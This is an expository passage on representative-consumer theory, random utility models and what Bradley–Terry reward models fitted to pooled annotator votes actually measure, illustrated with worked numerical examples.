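Jerison had already shown in 1984 that disagreement is possible even under this stricter requirement. His example had two people with fixed shares of total income and preferences close to Cobb–Douglas. The disagreement was so small that a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have made the representative agree with them.

The 1997 paper has a much larger one. Two people each have $100 to spend on meat and bread, and then the price of meat doubles. One readily replaces meat with bread, while the other wants meat and bread in fixed proportions. Jerison chose their tastes so that both need exactly $175 at the new price to be as well off as before. The amounts they need differ slightly at prices in between. When the price of meat has risen by half, the first person needs about $138.70 and the second needs $137.50.

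Jerison then supposes that anyone who falls even slightly below their original standard of living buys much less meat. This doesn't affect the $175, because a person who is fully compensated never falls below that standard, but it greatly reduces the compensation the representative needs. We calculate this compensation by raising the price in small steps. At each step we add enough money to cover the extra cost of the meat the pair are buying, and divide it equally between them. An equal share is slightly too little for the first person, who therefore buys less meat. The next price rise appears to cost the pair less, so we add less money. Soon both are short of money and buying little meat. By the time the price has doubled, the representative has needed only about $112 per person.

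The real consumers therefore need 56 per cent more income than the representative consumer does. If the price of meat doubled and each person's income rose to $140, the representative consumer would be better off than before, but both real consumers would be worse off.

These two people are unusual because bread is a Giffen good for both of them, meaning they buy more of it when its price rises, as the poor family did in the discussion of Hildenbrand's argument. Jerison (2006), a later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, adds that disagreements this large are possible only if the representative consumer also has a Giffen good.

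In more ordinary cases, the disagreement is limited. Suppose that in situation A the group could buy everything it buys in situation B and have money left over. Then at least one member could afford their own B basket in A with money left over, since otherwise the B baskets would together cost at least as much as the group has. That person must prefer A, so the members can't all prefer B.

We can apply this to the utility function √(x·y), which fitted the average purchases of Becker's shoppers. When the price of x doubled, the representative, who started with $100, needed about $141 to be as well off as before. Suppose the purchases come from people who do have coherent preferences, however varied. With an average of $150 each, they could buy their old total at the new prices, so at least one of them would be no worse off. The same argument in reverse shows that with less than about $133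 each, at least one of them must be worse off. The average amount that would leave them all exactly as well off as before is therefore between about $133 and $150, which is within about 6 per cent of the representative's $141.

This representative has homothetic preferences, and Jerison shows that disagreements with such a representative must be small for the price changes that economists usually study. The disagreements must also be small if each person has a fixed share of total income and all goods are normal, meaning that people buy more of each good as they get richer.

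Most macroeconomic models use a representative consumer with homothetic preferences. Jerison checked a famous 1987 calculation by Robert Lucas, in which a representative consumer would give up 42 per cent of initial consumption to raise its growth rate from 3 to 6 per cent a year. This taste for growth is surprisingly strong, and it might have arisen because the representative disagreed with the real consumers. Even in populations Jerison designed to make the disagreement as large as he could, the gap in the compensation needed was less than 3.4 per cent.

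This is a good answer to Kirman's point about welfare, at least for standard macroeconomic models. It doesn't answer his other criticisms, because it assumes that a representative exists and still matches the group after prices change. Jerison accepts that many communities have no such representative, so his bounds don't extend the method to many more cases.

### When the representative measures welfare

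Dow and Werlang (1986), in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, also give an example in which the representative consumer becomes better off while everyone it represents becomes worse off. The example depends on people's incomes jumping abruptly at certain prices. Their more useful result is that in economies without such jumps, some social welfare function ranks situations just as the representative does. Such a function scores a situation by how well off each person is in it.

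One way to build the function is to assign each combination of individual well-being the representative's utility in a situation that produces it. This would fail if each person were equally well off in two situations but the representative preferred one of them. We could then take a little money from everyone in the preferred situation, leaving them all worse off than in the other. If we took little enough, the representative would still prefer that situation to the other, violating our assumption of Pareto consistency.

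Samuelson's family always has a representative who passes this test, because the family distributes its income to maximise a social welfare function. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a group's demand can match that of one consumer even if its income distribution is not optimal for any social welfare function, and that this consumer can be Pareto inconsistent. The 1997 paper also describes a representative who is never Pareto inconsistent, even though the income distribution is not optimal for any social welfare function.

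Even when the representative consumer's preferences match a social welfare function, that function may be one few people would choose. Suppose one household has $180 and spends 10 per cent of it on rice, and another has $20 and spends 60 per cent of it on rice. Together they spend $30 of their $200 on rice. If these shares never change, their representative is a Cobb–Douglas consumer who spends 15 per cent of income on rice, whereas the average of the two households' shares is 35 per cent. A rise in the price of rice will therefore look fairly harmless, because the representative gives the rich household nine times as much weight as the poor one. Jerison warns that representatives generally give more weight to richer people, who consume more, so using a representative's preferences to measure social welfare may be undesirable even when it involves no contradiction.

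### One consumer behind the logit formula

We can also construct a representative for people who each pick one option from a list, as annotators do. Economists usually describe such choices with a random utility model, in which each person picks the option they like best but people's tastes differ. Person i's utility from option y is U(y) + e(i, y), where U(y) is common to everyone and e(i, y) is that person's own departure from it. If these departures are independent and follow a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, the share of people who choose y is

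s(y) = exp(U(y)) / Σ exp(U(z))

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the logit model. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula, with U in place of the score r.

Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988), in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, showed that a single consumer whose tastes have no random part can produce the same shares. This consumer chooses a mixture of options, with shares that add up to 1. In the version set out by Galichon (2026), in *The role of entropy in the logit model*, the chosen mixture maximises

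Σ s(y)·U(y) − Σ s(y)·log s(y)

The first sum is the average utility of the options in the mixture. The second part, including its minus sign, is the mixture's entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Entropy is zero if one option has the whole share and greatest if all the shares are equal.

A small increase in the share of y changes the total at the rate U(y) − log s(y) − 1. At the best mixture, this rate must be the same for every option, or the consumer could gain by shifting a little share from one option to another. So log s(y) equals U(y) minus a constant, which makes s(y) proportional to exp(U(y)), the logit formula.

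In the earlier example, response y won 70 of 100 votes against z, and the score gap was 0.85. If we set z's score at 0, the imagined consumer gets 0.85 from y alone, about 1.12 from an even mixture, and about 1.20 from the best mixture, which is 70 per cent y and 30 per cent z.

Anderson and colleagues interpret the entropy term as a taste for variety, but the people in the random utility model have no such taste, since each chooses a single option. Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022), in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, describe the same mismatch in grocery shopping. The representative consumer buys some of every brand, whereas a study of American grocery purchases found that people chose a single brand in more than 90 per cent of transactions within a product category. The representative consumer is a device for calculating the group's shares, and how they would change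 if an option improved, without following any individual.

The number the representative maximises can still be meaningful. Galichon shows that its maximum, 1.20 here, is also the average utility people get when each has their own favourite option. If everyone had to take y, the average would be 0.85, so letting people choose for themselves adds 0.35. Dubé and colleagues prove that for a wide range of such models, including logit, the representative is a valid measure of welfare if people can spend their whole budget on any quantity of the brand they choose, as with coffee sold by weight. Their proof doesn't cover goods that people must buy whole. It doesn't cover annotators either, because they aren't buying anything, even though the formula for the shares applies to them exactly whenever their votes fit the Bradley–Terry model.

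The difference matters when votes contain mistakes. Suppose again that all hundred annotators think y is better, but each has a 30 per cent chance of clicking the wrong button. The entropy term then reflects their mistakes rather than differences in taste. The representative consumer still prefers the mixture, at 1.20, to y alone, at 0.85, although every annotator would rather have y.

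## What pooled choices cannot reveal about the people who made them

As the example of 70 votes in a hundred showed, we can't tell from votes on one pair whether annotators disagree or only make mistakes. Votes on many other pairs often don't settle the question either. In economics, the standard test of group choices is whether any random utility model fits them. If one does, economists usually conclude that the people who made the choices are rational and have different tastes. But Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, show that the same choices can often come from a population in which nobody follows a ranking.

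### Diners who switch in opposite directions

One example is a restaurant that serves chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half the diners rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs last, while the other half prefer steak to chicken but also rank frogs' legs last. Suppose a different group replaces them, based on a diner in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs, which he never orders. Half the new diners behave like him, and the other half order steak from the shorter menu and chicken from the longer one.

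| Menu | Ranks chicken first | Ranks steak first | Switches to steak | Switches to chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | chicken | steak | chicken | steak |
| All three | chicken | steak | steak | chicken |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak | steak |

No ranking of the dishes explains the choices of either kind of switcher. But the restaurant sells the same number of each dish as before, whichever menu it offers, so an owner who only counts dishes sold can't tell that the customers have changed.

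The trick fails if the split is slightly uneven. Suppose 51 per cent of diners order chicken from the two-dish menu, 51 per cent order it from the full menu, and the rest order steak each time. At least 2 per cent must order chicken both times, since 51 and 51 add up to 102. Like everyone else, these diners prefer both chicken and steak to frogs' legs, so their choices fit the ranking chicken, steak, frogs' legs. At least 2 per cent of diners are therefore rational, but the other 98 per cent need not be.

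The same counting works for any sales figures for three dishes. Take one dish and add up its share of orders on the three menus that include it. A diner who picks it all three times has a coherent ranking with that dish at the top, so an incoherent diner picks it at most twice. If a fraction r of diners are coherent, the sum can't be more than

3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r

For chicken, the sum is 0.51 + 0.51 + 1 = 2.02, so r is at least 0.02. Caliari and Petri prove that this is the only kind of limit. If no dish's sum is above 2, the whole population could be incoherent. They give a similar condition for longer lists of options.

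These limits are called correlation bounds, because a population of coherent people can pass for an incoherent one only if its members' tastes differ enough. Customers who rank chicken first and those who rank steak first make the same choice from two of the four menus, so together they can pass for an incoherent population only if they are split exactly evenly. If the steak lovers instead ranked frogs' legs first, steak second and chicken last, they would disagree with the chicken lovers on every menu, and any split between one-third and two-thirds would be enough. When tastes are more varied, it is enough that no more than a quarter of the people share any one ranking.

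The irrational diners' mistakes must also differ from one another. Suppose the rational diners are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, and the irrational ones all choose steak over chicken but switch to chicken when frogs' legs are added to the menu. If a fraction q of diners are irrational, chicken's share is (1 − q)/2 on the two-dish menu and (1 − q)/3 + q on the full menu. If all diners were rational, adding a dish could never increase sales of another, so the data pass the test only if chicken's share does not rise. This requires q to be no more than one-seventh. If the irrational diners switch in both directions, with twice as many going one way as the other, the limit rises to one-third. If equal numbers switch each way, there is no limit. As with Becker's shoppers, irregular behaviour does not show up in the totals when it is varied enough.

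By this definition, one inconsistent choice makes someone irrational, so the result is less alarming than it sounds for long lists of options. With five dishes, which make 26 menus of at least two dishes, Caliari and Petri prove that sales from any coherent population are within 4 percentage points of sales that a population of only irrational people could produce. With ten dishes, they are within about a tenth of a point. But the irrational people in their proof each follow a ranking on all but one or two menus, which is close enough to rational for many purposes.

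The result also applies to the logit model, which economists often treat as the model of orderly random choice. The model gives every option on a menu some chance of being chosen, and data with this property are always consistent with some people being irrational. With three options, everyone could be irrational if no option's weight, exp(U), is more than twice another's.

### A town that passes although half its people fail

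In 2022, Im and Rehbeck found a version of this problem for two goods and two sets of prices, which Caliari and Petri generalise. The problem is easy to reproduce with the prices Dora and Emil faced. Everyone in a town has $6 a day to spend. On Monday rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

Half the townspeople always buy the more expensive food, so they buy 3 kilos of rice on Monday and 3 kilos of beans on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $3 on the other day, so these people break the weak axiom. The other half always buy the cheaper food, 6 kilos of beans on Monday and 6 kilos of rice on Tuesday. A town where half the people eat only rice and half eat only beans would produce the same sales records. The town therefore passes the test for a random utility model even though half its people fail the test for an individual, a result Im and Rehbeck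 call false acceptance.

In this setting, pooled choices can match those of a mix of consistent shoppers only if at most half the people always buy the more expensive food. If more than half did, fewer people would buy rice when it became cheaper, which no mix of consistent shoppers could produce.

The two explanations have different consequences for policy. A tax on rice would be a serious burden in a town where half the people eat nothing else. It would matter much less to people who happily eat whichever food is cheaper, and its effect on people whose purchases fit no ranking is hard to determine. Caliari and Petri conclude from a similar example that welfare judgments never follow from the data alone, because they also depend on what the analyst already believes about the people.

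We can learn more about individuals from records that fail the test than from records that pass. Suppose everyone buys rice on Monday, and on Tuesday, when rice is cheaper, 90 per cent buy rice and 10 per cent buy beans. This record fails because no mix of consistent shoppers could produce it. It also shows that exactly 10 per cent of people gave up rice when it became cheaper, and that the other 90 per cent are consistent. In the town that passed, the inconsistent share could be anything from zero to a half.

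### One perfect fit and two very different pools

Annotators usually compare only two responses at a time, so we can't see whether a third would change their choices. If an annotator has fixed answers for the three pairs that three responses form, those answers can be incoherent only if they form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many annotators could still have cyclic preferences even when a Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices perfectly.

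Suppose 10,000 annotators each compare responses a, b and c in pairs. Of these, 6,000 prefer a to b, 6,000 prefer b to c, and 6,923 prefer a to c. The odds are 1.5 for a over b, 1.5 for b over c, and 2.25 (6,923 to 3,077) for a over c. Since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with score gaps of about 0.41 between a and b, 0.41 between b and c, and 0.81 between a and c.

People with strict rankings could have produced these votes. Give the responses weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, and draw each annotator's favourite with chances in proportion to the weights. Then draw second place from the remaining two in the same way. This is the Plackett–Luce model. The share of annotators who rank a first, b second and c third is

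2.25/4.75 × 1.5/2.5 = 28.42 per cent

The table shows this pool next to one in which most people have no ranking.

| An annotator's answers | Pool with rankings | Mostly cyclic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a, b, c | 2,842 | 2,923 |
| Ranks a, c, b | 1,895 | 0 |
| Ranks b, a, c | 2,186 | 0 |
| Ranks b, c, a | 972 | 0 |
| Ranks c, a, b | 1,263 | 0 |
| Ranks c, b, a | 842 | 0 |
| Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 3,077 |
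| Cycle: b over a, c over b, a over c | 0 | 4,000 |

In the pool with rankings, 2,842 + 1,895 + 1,263 = 6,000 people prefer a to b. In the cyclic pool, the 2,923 people with a ranking and the 3,077 who cycle in one direction prefer a to b and b to c, which also makes 6,000. The 2,923 with a ranking and the 4,000 who cycle in the other direction prefer a to c, which makes 6,923. The two pools have identical fitted scores, even though 71 per cent of the people in the cyclic pool have no ranking.

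This is the highest possible figure for these votes. Taken in a circle, the vote shares are 60 per cent for a over b, 60 per cent for b over c and 30.8 per cent for c over a. People who cycle in this direction give all three answers, so they can't exceed the smallest share, 30.8 per cent. At most 40 per cent can cycle the other way, because they give none of these answers and the largest share is 60 per cent. Together, at most 70.8 per cent of people can cycle, which is 100 per cent minus the gap between the largest and smallest shares.

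A fitted Bradley–Terry model never predicts a share of exactly zero or 100 per cent, so even a perfect fit cannot rule out annotators with cyclic preferences, though it may limit them to a very small share. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* with 99 per cent of the votes each, a perfect fit means that *a* beats *c* with 99.99 per cent, and only about 1 per cent of annotators can have cyclic preferences. A perfect fit also never proves that anyone lacks a ranking, because a population with Plackett–Luce rankings can always produce the same vote shares.

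The cyclic pool is unlikely to occur in practice, because it needs large groups of people who cycle in opposite directions, and the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences at all is weak. But the example shows that a good fit is not evidence against such a pool. Keeping each person's three answers together would be an easy way to get better evidence. In the pool with rankings, nobody's answers would form a circle, compared with 71 per cent of people in the cyclic pool. If everyone shared the fitted scores and voted with independent random errors, about 22 per cent would give circular answers in a single round.

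### When the model does not fit

A poor fit is also hard to interpret. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) cites a snack-choice experiment by John Clithero in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent of the time. Given the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that participants would choose KitKat over fruit snacks about 88 per cent of the time.

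People with fixed rankings who find every comparison easy could produce these figures, although an economist might conclude that people struggle to compare a chocolate bar with a fruit snack and so choose almost at random between them. Suppose 58 per cent rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks, and 3 per cent rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's. Another 23 per cent rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's, and the remaining 16 per cent rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat. KitKat then beats M&M's by 58 + 3 + 23 = 84 per cent, and the other two figures also match. In this dataset and another on how similar images look, Si finds that differences between people explain the choices better than difficult comparisons do.

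By the calculation above, up to 55 per cent of Clithero's participants could have had cyclic preferences. The maximum was higher, at 71 per cent, for the votes that fitted perfectly, so a better fit does not mean that a smaller share of people could be incoherent.

Pooled votes can occasionally prove that differing tastes alone cannot explain them. Suppose 90 per cent of people choose a over b, 90 per cent choose b over c, but only 60 per cent choose a over c, which leaves 40 per cent choosing c over a. The shares choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. As in the test applied to Tversky's data, no mix of rankings can produce a sum above 2. If each person answered all three questions, at least 20 per cent gave circular answers. Si points out that a single person could produce these figures by having a clear ranking but finding a and c hard to compare.

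Pooled comparisons reveal the probability that a vote favours one response over another for a given prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats this probability as the basic information in the data, however the votes came about. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores match it as closely as the formula allows. They are useful for predicting the next vote from the same pool, but they do not show why the votes in that pool are split.

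### Three meanings of an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much an anonymous vote leaves undetermined about the annotators' preferences. They consider one comparison at a time and make no assumption about scores or rankings. Each annotator may favour y, favour z, or have no preference when asked. If the website requires an answer, annotators with no preference choose y or z with equal probability.

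An even split between y and z has three simple explanations. Each annotator may have a preference that varies at random from one viewing to the next. Half the annotators may always favour y and the other half always favour z. Or none of them may have a preference. Mixtures of these are also possible.

A lopsided vote only slightly narrows the range of possible explanations. When y wins 70 of 100 votes, up to 60 of the annotators may have had no preference and chosen at random, since 40 supporters of y and half of those 60 would produce the 70 votes. The same result could also come from 70 annotators who consistently prefer y and 30 who consistently prefer the alternative.

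A developer might respond differently to each case, by averaging away random errors, giving each camp the answers it likes, or finding out why nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two explanations predict the same anonymous votes, any rule for choosing between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however many anonymous votes are collected.

#### Asking the same person twice

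Asking the same question twice separates a lasting division from random changes of mind. Write q for the chance that a particular annotator picks y, and p for the average of q over all annotators. Two votes from different annotators disagree if one is for y and the other for z, which has a chance of

2p(1 − p)

Two votes from the same annotator disagree with a chance of 2q(1 − q). Averaged over annotators, this is 2p minus twice the average of q². The difference between the two rates is therefore

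2 × (average of q² − p²) = 2 × variance of q

This is zero if all annotators have the same q, however erratic they are, and positive only if some favour y more than others do.

Saravanan and colleagues count a vote for y as +1 and a vote for z as −1, so an annotator who votes for y with probability q has an average vote of 2q − 1. They define persistent disagreement as the variance of this average across annotators. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so persistent disagreement is four times the variance of q. The disagreement between people minus the disagreement within a person is then half the persistent disagreement.

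Suppose half the annotators pick y 80 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 20 per cent of the time. Two annotators chosen at random disagree half the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. Doubling the difference of 0.18 gives a persistent disagreement of 0.36, on a scale where a permanent fifty-fifty division scores 1.

#### Letting people say they have no preference

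Repeated questions can't identify people with no preference, because their random answers look just like random changes of mind. A "no preference" button reveals these people, but the button alone can't distinguish random changes of mind from lasting disagreement between people, since nobody presses it in either case. We need both kinds of data to tell the three explanations apart.

| Explanation for an even split | Two different people disagree | Same person disagrees with herself | Press "no preference" |
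|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences change at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two permanent camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The derivation requires an annotator's two answers to be independent except for the influence of her stable traits. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random clicking look like a firm opinion. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will also seem to have a lasting preference, unless the website changes the order the second time.

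In any repeat test, a lasting difference may reflect how people understand the question rather than what they value. Saravanan and colleagues' "no preference" category also combines people who like both responses equally with people who refuse to answer or find the responses impossible to compare.

The only tests of the method used synthetic data generated from the assumptions of its own theorems. The simulations covered comparisons with little lasting disagreement, comparisons with a lot of it, and comparisons where many annotators had no preference. The anonymous votes were constructed to look the same in all three situations, and a rule that used only those votes did about as well as guessing at telling them apart. When the rule could also use repeated votes and a "no preference" option, it identified all three reliably. These results confirm that the formulas work when annotators behave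 as assumed, but they don't show that real annotators behave that way.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. The simulations used 512 anonymous votes on each comparison and up to 64 votes or pairs of votes of each richer kind. To guarantee a correct verdict on one comparison with 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula would require about 9,000 pairs of repeated votes and 36,000 anonymous votes. That guarantee is very cautious, but real comparisons often get only one vote. Developers would have to estimate the rates across groups of similar comparisons, which would lose some detail. The repeated judgments in PRISM, which Ghafouri and colleagues examined, are far too few for this.

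### What votes hide about strength of preference

A developer may care how strongly people prefer a response, not just how many prefer it. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) suppose that annotators belong to several types, each of which scores responses differently and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one. They argue that a single language model for everyone should aim for the highest average score across types. But they prove that even which response has the higher average cannot be determined from anonymous votes.

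Suppose y wins 60 per cent of the votes against z. If every annotator picks y 60 per cent of the time, the average score gap is 0.41 in favour of y. Now suppose instead that 80 per cent of annotators pick y three times out of four, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10. The other 20 per cent pick z 999 times out of 1,000, a gap of 6.91 in favour of z. In this pool, y still gets 60 per cent of the votes, but the average gap is

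0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 6.91 = −0.50

So z now has the higher average. A large group that mildly prefers y and a small group that strongly prefers z have together produced the same votes as a group whose members all agree.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that the usual methods of fitting a model can't recover the variance of these score gaps from anonymous votes. An approximate estimate is possible if each vote is paired with another from the same person. The estimate is the variance of q divided by the square of the Bradley–Terry curve's slope at the average gap. The variance of q also separates a lasting division from random changes of mind.

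This works best when the types are not too far apart. An annotator who picks z 999 times in 1,000 has a gap of 6.91, and one who picks it 9,999 times in 10,000 has a gap of 9.21. Nobody will ask one person enough times to tell these two apart. Yet if the small group in the example had the larger gap, the average would move from −0.50 to −0.96. So even data that link each annotator's votes can leave the average uncertain when some people have very strong preferences.

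Even when the estimates are good, Shirali and colleagues call a model trained in this way "a functional tool for decision-making rather than a true representation" of people's collective interests.

### Choosing one response out of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that voting on a wider range of pairs doesn't solve the problem. They assume that an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and accuracy. Suppose half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half pick a response with probability 0.9, the second half pick it with probability 0.1, so the pooled votes split evenly. This happens on every pair of responses, whatever the weights are. Two groups with strong opposing preferences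 therefore produce the same pooled data as two groups with weak ones, or as annotators with no preference at all. Even an infinite number of annotators wouldn't change this if each cast only one vote.

Their solution is to ask each annotator for a favourite out of three responses. Take a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Half the annotators give them scores of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. Every pair still splits evenly. But with all three on offer, the logit formula gives the medium answer a share of

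1 / (exp(2) + 1 + exp(−2)) = 12 per cent

and the other two get 44 per cent each. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. The low share for the medium answer reveals the two camps, although each person has made only one choice and nobody has recorded who made it.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that choices of this kind can reveal the whole distribution of weights in the population. The result requires a very large number of annotators and responses that vary enough in their features, and it assumes that everyone's scores are weighted sums of features the researcher already knows.

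That last assumption makes every annotator coherent apart from random error. Without it, Caliari and Petri's count applies to these three answers as it did to chicken, steak and frogs' legs. The short answer gets 44 per cent of the choices when all three are on offer and 50 per cent in each of its pairs, for a total of 1.44. The long answer has the same total and the medium one has less. All three totals are well below 2, so every annotator in this pool could be incoherent, and there might be no camps at all.

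## What a reward model measures when annotators differ

Developers usually fit one set of scores to pooled votes without knowing why the annotators disagree, but we can still work out what the scores measure. Under fairly simple conditions, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. Ranking by this score is equivalent to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France.

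### Predicted wins equal actual wins

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and the model is free to give each response any score. Write P(a, b) for the share of votes that a wins against b, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(a) − r(b)). Each pair contributes

P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + P(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

to the logarithm of the probability of the votes, and the fit makes the total over all pairs as large as possible. A small increase in r(a) changes this pair's contribution at the rate

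P(a, b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))

This is the share a actually wins against b minus the share the model predicts. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero across all of a's opponents, because otherwise a small change in r(a) would improve the fit. Each response's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, even though the model may be wrong about every pair.

It follows that responses with more wins get higher scores. If an extra response with score t were compared with every existing response z, its predicted number of wins would be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all z, which rises with t. When t equals r(a), this sum is a's actual wins plus one half, because the extra response would split the votes evenly with a. Likewise, when t equals r(b), the sum is b's actual wins plus one half. So a has a higher score than b exactly when a has more wins, and therefore a higher Borda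 score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The early versions assumed that the true winning chances followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but the derivation above doesn't need that assumption. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors published a result close to the general one in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the equality to reward models.

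If one response wins every vote, raising its score always improves the fit, so engineers can add a small penalty for large scores to keep it finite. The penalty makes predicted wins differ slightly from actual wins, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores still follow the Borda order.

The derivation uses only the vote shares, so it doesn't matter why the votes are split. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or mood, or whether the annotator was told to pick the most helpful answer or the least harmful one. The model combines all these influences by the same rule.

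### A ranking that no annotator holds

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 55 per cent of its votes against B and 55 per cent against C, for a total of 1.10. B wins 45 per cent against A and all its votes against C, for a total of 1.45. C's total is 0.45. The scores must therefore put B first, A second and C last, an order that none of the annotators holds.

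If we set B's score at 0, the best fit gives A about −0.53 and C about −1.52. With these scores, the model's predictions are fairly inaccurate.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| C over A | 45% | 27% |

Every prediction in the table is 18 points too low. With three responses, the errors always have this circular pattern, because the model must get each response's total right. If it underestimates A against B, it must overestimate A against C by the same amount, and the same applies to B and C.

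A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so the majority votes form the ranking A, B, C, with no Condorcet cycle, and 55 per cent of annotators hold that ranking themselves. Bradley–Terry scores could follow this order, but the fitted scores put B above A because B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

B may still be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45 per cent rank A last. Suppose the larger group values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B's average value is then 9.45 and A's is 5.5. The larger group might instead value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the smaller group values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8. A's average is then 9.1 and B's is 5.05. Both cases produce the same votes, so the fit puts B first in both.

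A common way of preparing the data would change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first reduce the votes on each pair of responses to a single label for the one the majority preferred. Fitting the scores to these labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. The votes in this pool contain no noise, so a developer who took this step to remove noise would instead be deciding which group gets its favourite.

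The annotators could also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group pretended to rank C above B, B's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90, and A would come first with 1.10. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda rule can be manipulated this way, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem. Annotators would need to know roughly how others would vote and care about the result, which is more plausible on a public website than among paid contractors with thousands of pairs to compare.

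### Averaging ranks instead of utilities

We can also calculate a Borda score one annotator at a time. For each annotator, take the share of the other responses that they rank below the one in question, and then average these shares over everyone. In the example, B beats half of the other responses for 55 per cent of annotators and all of them for 45 per cent, so its Borda score is

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725

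This is B's total of 1.45 divided by two, the number of its opponents. An average of utilities would depend on how much each person likes B. The Borda score uses only B's position in each person's ranking, so it ignores how much more a person likes one option than another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this changes the winner even though the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

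| Share of annotators | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Response a has by far the highest average, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But 90 per cent prefer b to c. The Borda scores are therefore 60 per cent for a, 65 per cent for b and 25 per cent for c, and the fitted model puts b ahead of a by about 0.15.

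The gap between the two methods can be much larger. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, and option 1 has the highest. But the Borda score drops from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8, and rises only to 0.55 at option 1, the same as option 0.45. The scores that the researchers fitted to comparisons between these options closely followed the Borda scores.

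Some disagreement is harmless. Suppose each annotator's utility for a response is a shared average plus a personal departure from it. If the departures are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the Borda order matches the order of average utilities. This assumption would reasonably describe careless annotators who judge every response equally badly. The assumption fails in the simulation because annotators differ only about options from 0.8 upwards.

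People often differ greatly in how much they care about the same response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. For a minority, the same information could decide whether they can afford to go. A vote counts the same whether it reflects a slight annoyance or a large benefit, so the model learns the majority's preference and leaves the grants out.

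Average utility isn't the right target everywhere. A developer who followed it would give the most weight to whoever had the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Critics often say this rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt, since most people would accept a bland answer about a medical dose more readily than a bland poem.

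### How the choice of comparisons changes the scores

Annotators rarely compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for responses that developers draw at random from any distribution. The fitted scores then follow each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, so its score depends on which opponents developers tend to draw.

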